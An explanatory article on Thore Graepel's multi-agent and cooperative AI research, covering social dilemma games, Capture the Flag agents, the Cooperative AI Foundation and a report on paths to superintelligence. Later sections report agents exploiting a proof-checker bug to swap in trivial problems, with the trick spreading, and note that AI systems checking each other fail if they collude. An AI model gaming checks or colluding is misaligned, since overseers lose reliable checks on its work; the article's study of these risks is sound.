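Go is a simple social setting. One player's win is the other's loss, so neither can gain by cooperating. On his website, Graepel gives three reasons for studying multi-agent learning more broadly:

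- Much of the world's complexity comes from agents interacting, on scales up to nation states. Artificial agents therefore need social skills, and above all the ability to cooperate with people, organisations and other machines.
- Many intelligent agents consist of smaller ones. A company consists of people, and he suggests that even the global market economy can count as an agent made up of firms. Designers might build AI in the same way.
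- Human intelligence evolved through cooperation and competition among species, tribes and individuals. Learning agents may likewise need a rich world of other agents, in which they keep setting each other harder problems.

AlphaGo's self-play is a small example of this last process, because its opponents improved as it did. The argument about social skills leads towards cooperative AI. The arguments from composite agents and from evolution are mainly about making AI more capable, which could also make it harder to control.

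### Apples, wolves and social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, but each has a reason not to. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a paper with Graepel as its last author, define it with four payoffs. R is each player's reward when both cooperate, and P is what each gets when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The conditions are:

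R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

The condition 2R > T + S means that steady cooperation gives players a higher total payoff than taking turns exploiting each other. If T > R, a player may defect out of greed, and if P > S, out of fear of being exploited. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both T > R and P > S hold, for example with R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0.

This standard model treats cooperation as a single choice. In practice, cooperating takes a long series of actions, which people have to learn. Leibo and colleagues therefore replaced the single choice with a policy, the rule an agent uses to pick each action in a small video game. A game is a sequential social dilemma if its cooperative and defecting policies earn payoffs that meet the conditions above.

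In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each. They can also fire a beam that removes an agent from the game for a set time after two hits. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Each agent had its own small neural network and treated the other as part of the environment. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long removed agents stayed out, trained the agents for 40 million steps, and measured how often they fired.

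The agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and they fired less when apples were plentiful. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When aggression changed later, it almost always increased.

Leibo and colleagues then matched the peaceful and aggressive policies against each other in every combination. Most of the settings that produced a dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Against an aggressive opponent, an aggressive agent did better than a peaceful one, because two aggressive agents kept removing each other, which gave each some time alone with the apples.

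A second game, Wolfpack, rewards two wolves for catching prey, and gives each wolf a larger reward if both are close by at the capture. The wolves hunted together more often when the group reward was larger. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation is that the extra capacity helped agents learn the harder behaviour in each game, since shooting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

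This is the study's most useful result for thinking about more capable AI, although it comes from comparing only two network sizes. It counts against assuming either that smarter agents will be more cooperative or that they will be less so.

In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. In the classical theory of repeated games, patience usually makes cooperation easier because players can threaten to retaliate later. In Gathering, however, removing a rival takes time now and brings extra apples later, so patience favours aggression. Graepel and his colleagues also looked for ways to make agents cooperate. Their 2018 paper *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas* reported that an aversion to unequal rewards can help.

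### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) tested teamwork in a much richer world. The study appeared in *Science* in 2019, with Graepel as the last of 18 authors. The agents played a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena, in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Players can tag opponents to send them back to base. Each game lasted five minutes and used a new map, so the agents could not memorise routes.

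The agents saw only the pixels on their screen and the game's points. The researchers trained 30 of them at the same time in two-against-two games, choosing teammates and opponents of similar skill. Learning took place on two levels:

- Each agent used reinforcement learning to collect its own internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent.
- From time to time, a weaker agent copied a stronger one's network, rewards and training settings, with small random changes. Over many rounds, this selected the internal rewards that led to winning.

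The internal rewards were necessary because a win or loss gives too little feedback on thousands of actions. A version trained only on wins and losses learned nothing. The full version discovered familiar human tactics, such as defending its base and waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear.

In the main test, 40 people with experience of first-person games played in random teams with and against the agents, without knowing which players were human. Pairs of humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than pairs of agents. Humans beat two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won 5% of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with unfamiliar partners. This is weak evidence, because a skilled agent could win without coordinating much with its partner. Human teammates were also not allowed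 to talk to each other, which removed one of their main advantages.

Some of the agents' lead came from speed and aim. They tried to tag an opponent 258 milliseconds after first seeing one, compared with 559 for people, and hit with 80% of their shots, compared with 48%. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to human level, the agents still won more often than people did, but this test was against the game's scripted bots. In a similar test, the researchers slowed the agents' successful tags, but only to an average of 448 milliseconds, compared with 627 for people. It is therefore hard to know how much of the agents' lead came from better tactics.

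Two professional games testers, who could talk to each other, did far better than the other human players. On one fixed map, after six hours of practice, they beat the agents consistently by working out which routes the agents usually took, drawing maps and planning around those routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

The study rated teams by adding up their members' Elo ratings, which may also be a weakness. This assumes that a team's skill is the sum of its members' skills, which had seemed doubtful for TrueSkill in Halo 2's capture-the-flag games. The direct results against people do not depend on this assumption.

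### From game worlds to deployed systems

Game worlds allow controlled experiments. Researchers can change only the supply of apples, retrain the agents and see whether they become more aggressive. The Gathering experiments are therefore good evidence that agents can learn to attack each other without being rewarded for it, but they don't show how often this will happen among AI systems in real use. The agents could not negotiate, make binding agreements or appeal to an authority, all of which help people cooperate. Leibo and colleagues limited their model to the part of cooperation that comes from habit, without conscious deliberation.

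Capture the Flag instead tested coordination between teammates, who win or lose together and so have little reason to betray each other. The agents' success does not show whether they would share with a rival when apples were scarce. The testers' victories on the fixed map apply more directly to deployed systems, because they show that good results with randomly chosen people do not guarantee good results against people who have time to look for weaknesses.

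Researchers still use sequential social dilemmas to study trained agents, as in *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of tests for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Agents built on language models differ because they have learned from a great deal of human writing, including what people think about fairness and revenge, before they face a dilemma. Scarcity might affect them less than it affected the agents in Gathering, or they might be quicker to see the advantage of removing a rival. Tests on agents that learned only from game rewards cannot show which is more likely.

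## Cooperative AI, superintelligence and his public views

The agents that fought over apples at DeepMind could not negotiate or make binding promises. In 2020 Graepel and seven co-authors proposed a research field to study such abilities directly. He later joined the board of the field's main charity, and in 2026 he co-wrote a report on how AI might surpass human level, partly through groups of cooperating agents.

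### The proposal for a new field

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) began as a draft in August 2019 and came out in December 2020 for a workshop at NeurIPS. Its first author, Allan Dafoe, worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. The other seven authors, with Graepel listed last, worked at DeepMind.

The paper defines a problem of cooperation as one in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. The agents may be people, machines or organisations. Dafoe and colleagues group the skills they need under four headings, and illustrate them with self-driving cars and pandemics:

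- Understanding: a car needs to work out what others on the road want, believe and can do. For example, has the pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone noticed the car?
- Communication: a car that spots debris should be able to warn the cars behind it. In a pandemic, governments need to give each other reliable news of an outbreak, even when the subject is sensitive.
- Commitment: a driver waiting for a parking space would let other cars pass if they could credibly promise not to take it. Governments have the same difficulty with agreements to share medical supplies, which they face great pressure to break in a crisis.
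- Institutions: these are norms, laws and other structures that support cooperation. A navigation app might coordinate drivers' routes so that some gain and none lose, but it would also have to give each driver a reason to follow its advice.

### Why aligning each system with its user is not enough

Much research on AI alignment is about how to make one system do what one person wants. Suppose this research succeeded, and two people each had a perfectly loyal AI assistant. If the assistants met in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each would do best for its owner by defecting. Both owners would then be worse off than if the assistants had cooperated, even though neither assistant had disobeyed.

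Dafoe and colleagues pointed out that machines will often act for particular people and affect others in the process. They expected many researchers to concentrate on agents with a common goal, and wanted more research on situations with mixed motives, where trust, deception and commitment become problems.

Researchers had already studied systems of many agents for decades, and Sarit Kraus had argued in 1997 for studying agents with partly conflicting interests. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged this history and called the field an "independent bet" that bringing together specialists in these areas would be productive. They also defended the name "cooperative AI" because it describes the purpose of the research, while "game theory" and "multi-agent AI" describe only subjects. A sceptic could call this rebranding, and the paper offers no experiments to counter that criticism. The example of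 the two assistants is a better defence, because making each one more loyal to its owner would not fix the outcome.

In May 2021, a comment in *Nature*, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground", presented the case for cooperative AI to a wider scientific audience. Graepel was the last of its six authors. They divided the field by who is cooperating: machines with machines, machines with people, or people with each other through AI tools. They also argued that AI's successes in games such as chess and Go had left cooperative skills largely unexplored.

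### When cooperation does harm

One objection is that cooperation can be harmful, as when criminals work together. The paper's definition refers to the joint welfare of a given set of agents, which need not include everyone they affect. If two shops' pricing systems learn to keep prices high, they are cooperating well by this definition, but customers pay more.

Dafoe and colleagues accept that cooperative skill has downsides. Agents can use it to exclude others or collude against them. Some of the same abilities are useful for coercion, and it can be hard to learn to cooperate without also learning to coerce and compete. The Cooperative AI Foundation says on its website, for example, that understanding other agents makes it easier to deceive them, and that an agent that can commit to an agreement can also commit to a threat.

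CAIF responds by aiming for "differential progress", which means advancing skills that raise welfare in many settings faster than skills that are equally useful for harm. This aim is reasonable but hard to apply, because the ability to make commitments belongs in both groups. How a commitment device works may matter more than the general skill. For instance, a contract that takes effect only when both sides accept it is harder to use as a threat than a device that lets one agent bind itself alone.

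In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which sorts failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other, as in the fights over apples. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should not. The report also describes seven factors that make these failures more likely, including unequal information, selection pressures and commitment problems.

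Better cooperative skills should reduce miscoordination and conflict, but they could make collusion worse. This matters for AI oversight because some safety plans use one AI system to check another, and the check fails if the two collude.

### Trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation

CAIF announced Graepel's appointment on 30 October 2025. Norman and Hammond cited the two founding papers, his research on multi-agent learning and the range of his experience, including the privacy work on Facebook Likes. They called him "a champion of responsible innovation in AI" and wrote that he sees cooperative social skills among artificial agents as fundamental.

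The foundation started with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder. It funds research, supports students and runs events. Its website lists the trustees but doesn't describe their duties. A charity's trustees normally oversee its strategy, finances and senior appointments and leave daily work to the staff.

The board has close ties to the field's founders and funders. Four of the six trustees (Graepel, Dafoe, Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft) wrote the *Nature* comment together. A fifth, Jesse Clifton, works for Macroscopic Ventures, and the sixth is Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. The trustees know the subject well, but they may be less inclined than outsiders to ask whether the original approach is working.

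Since Graepel joined, CAIF has named new PhD fellows, held a summer school and completed its first fellowship programme in Africa. In August and September 2026 it published lessons from recent safety incidents involving several agents and a memo on how to govern multi-agent systems.

Its largest announcement came on 11 June 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) invited researchers worldwide to apply for grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million. ARIA is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, and Google's charitable arm also supported the call. If every grant were at the upper limit for its tier, the fund would pay for about 33 smaller projects or 10 larger ones. It covers four areas:

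- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- the science of how groups of agents gain abilities or become unstable
- the security of systems for identity, reputation and commitment
- ways to monitor and control large populations of agents already in use

CAIF reasoned that most teams of agents still work for a single owner, but agents with different owners are starting to meet on shared digital infrastructure. These agents face the same situation as the two loyal assistants, on a much larger scale. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) adds that most safety evaluations still test models in isolation, and that nobody has good tools for predicting when a large group of agents will suddenly behave in a new way.

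In September CAIF named Brigit Goebelbecker as its first chief executive, starting in October. According to *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026), she had spent two years on strategy at the UK AI Security Institute while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. Hadfield, who chairs the board, commented on the appointment for the trustees.

None of these announcements mentions Graepel. As a trustee, he may have had a say in choosing the chief executive, and his employer at the time helped fund the June call, but there is no public evidence of what he contributed to either.

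### What "From AGI to ASI" means by superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, which Graepel co-wrote with Genewein and twelve others, considers what might happen after AI reaches human level. It sets a far higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) than for AGI. An ASI has to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually every task people care about. In the paper's rough guide, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time.

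To treat intelligence as a continuum, the report borrows a formal measure from Shane Legg, its last author, and Marcus Hutter, another co-author. The Legg–Hutter score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every task μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V is the agent's expected reward on that task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

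AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, starts with a prior that favours simple worlds and updates it by Bayes' rule. It uses the kind of Bayesian inference Graepel worked on early in his career, but with no limit on computing power, and no real computer can run it. In the report, Genewein and colleagues use the score only as a loose guide, mainly to support the view that human intelligence is one point on a long scale, with no obvious reason for machines to stop at that point.

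They describe four ways to get from AGI to ASI:

- Developers keep scaling up models, data and computing power. It is unclear how long they can keep this up and how much ability it would add.
- Researchers find a fundamentally different design or training method, which is almost impossible to forecast.
- Many human-level systems work together as a group that is more capable than any of them.
- AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, and so on. This could fizzle out quickly or lead to explosive growth.

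Several of these could happen at once and speed each other up. The report also lists seven things that could slow progress, each with possible remedies or counter-pressures.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good human-made training data runs out | Simulations, self-play and other generated data |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy cannot keep up | Income from AI; greater efficiency |
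| Current methods | Large pretrained networks prove insufficient | New designs, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | AI systems that do research |
| Abstraction | Systems trained on human ideas cannot form new concepts | Learning from direct interaction with the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability above human level | Tests written by AI; open-ended scientific goals |
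| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

The report compares the growing difficulty of research with the growth in computing power. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, developers could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after about 15 months. The report acknowledges that this would speed up only the thinking, because experiments in chemistry or biology would still take just as long.

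Genewein and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that AI will probably either stall before AGI or pass fairly smoothly into a weak form of ASI. They write that reaching ASI within a decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed", but they do not predict it. They also assume that researchers will solve alignment well enough, and stress that this is "by no means a given". Their scenarios therefore describe what AI might become able to do, and give little reason for confidence that it would be safe.

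### Superintelligence from groups of agents

The group pathway is closest to Graepel's research and his interest in agents made of smaller agents. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a fully automated company, which might pursue goals and solve problems that none of its member systems could handle alone.

Such a group could organise itself through a market, with agents buying and selling services and prices directing their effort, or it could have a central planner. Human organisations need layers of management partly because one person can talk to only a few others at a time. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee at once, and the employees might all be copies of the same system.

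The report cites an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the population of AI systems could increase about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a thousand human-level systems would become more than 15 million in three years. If large groups are much more capable than their members, ASI would not require any individual system to exceed human level.

This pathway depends on whether they are. Human groups gain from working in parallel and from combining different specialists. Copies of one model could work in parallel to search a million documents quickly, but if they all misunderstand the same concept, adding more copies will not correct the mistake. Genewein and colleagues write that today's AI groups often gain more from parallel work than from specialisation, and they leave open how far identical models can complement each other. They call for "multi-agent scaling laws" that would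 measure how a group's ability changes with its size, organisation and type of task.

Groups of agents also create control problems. The report describes a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, who asked a group of agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues concluded that the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish cheats or get the experimenters to step in.

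The case supports the 2020 paper's emphasis on institutions. The agents at the conference had enough understanding and communication, and communication helped the cheating spread. The objectors had no authority that would act on their complaints. This is a single simulated case, though. Genewein and colleagues also warn that AI referees would need protection against collusion and against waves of persuasion from other agents.

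### The post-AGI team and his own statements

Norman and Hammond say Graepel led a team on post-AGI futures at Google DeepMind, but its members and research programme are not publicly known. *From AGI to ASI* covers the same subject and may have come partly from the team, but it is not presented as the team's work. In 2026, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute to publish essays on AGI. Its first authors include Legg and Rohin Shah, a colleague of Dafoe's. The institute has no known link to Graepel's team.

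He states his own position most clearly on his website, where he argues for machines that can cooperate. He also gave a TEDx talk about his work in 2019. On 1 February 2022 Google DeepMind released "Better together", a podcast episode on cooperative AI that interviewed him and three others. The credits list him as being at DeepMind, although Altos Labs had announced his new job 13 days earlier, so he probably recorded the interview before he left. He returned to Google DeepMind's podcast in March 2026 for an episode on AlphaGo.

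Graepel co-wrote a 2026 article in *Nature*, "How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics". Genewein and colleagues cite it for the point that AI can make researchers more creative by helping them find ideas. The Partnership on AI describes his role in reviewing DeepMind's research proposals, which indicates that he took possible harms seriously enough to spend time on them, but it does not say which harms worried him most.

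Graepel does not appear to have published a personal forecast for AGI, an estimate of human extinction risk or a position on regulation. The "decade or two" in *From AGI to ASI* is the joint wording of fourteen people, and the report discusses deliberate slowdown as a possibility without recommending it. It is unclear whether he signed the best-known public statements on AI risk, such as the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction.
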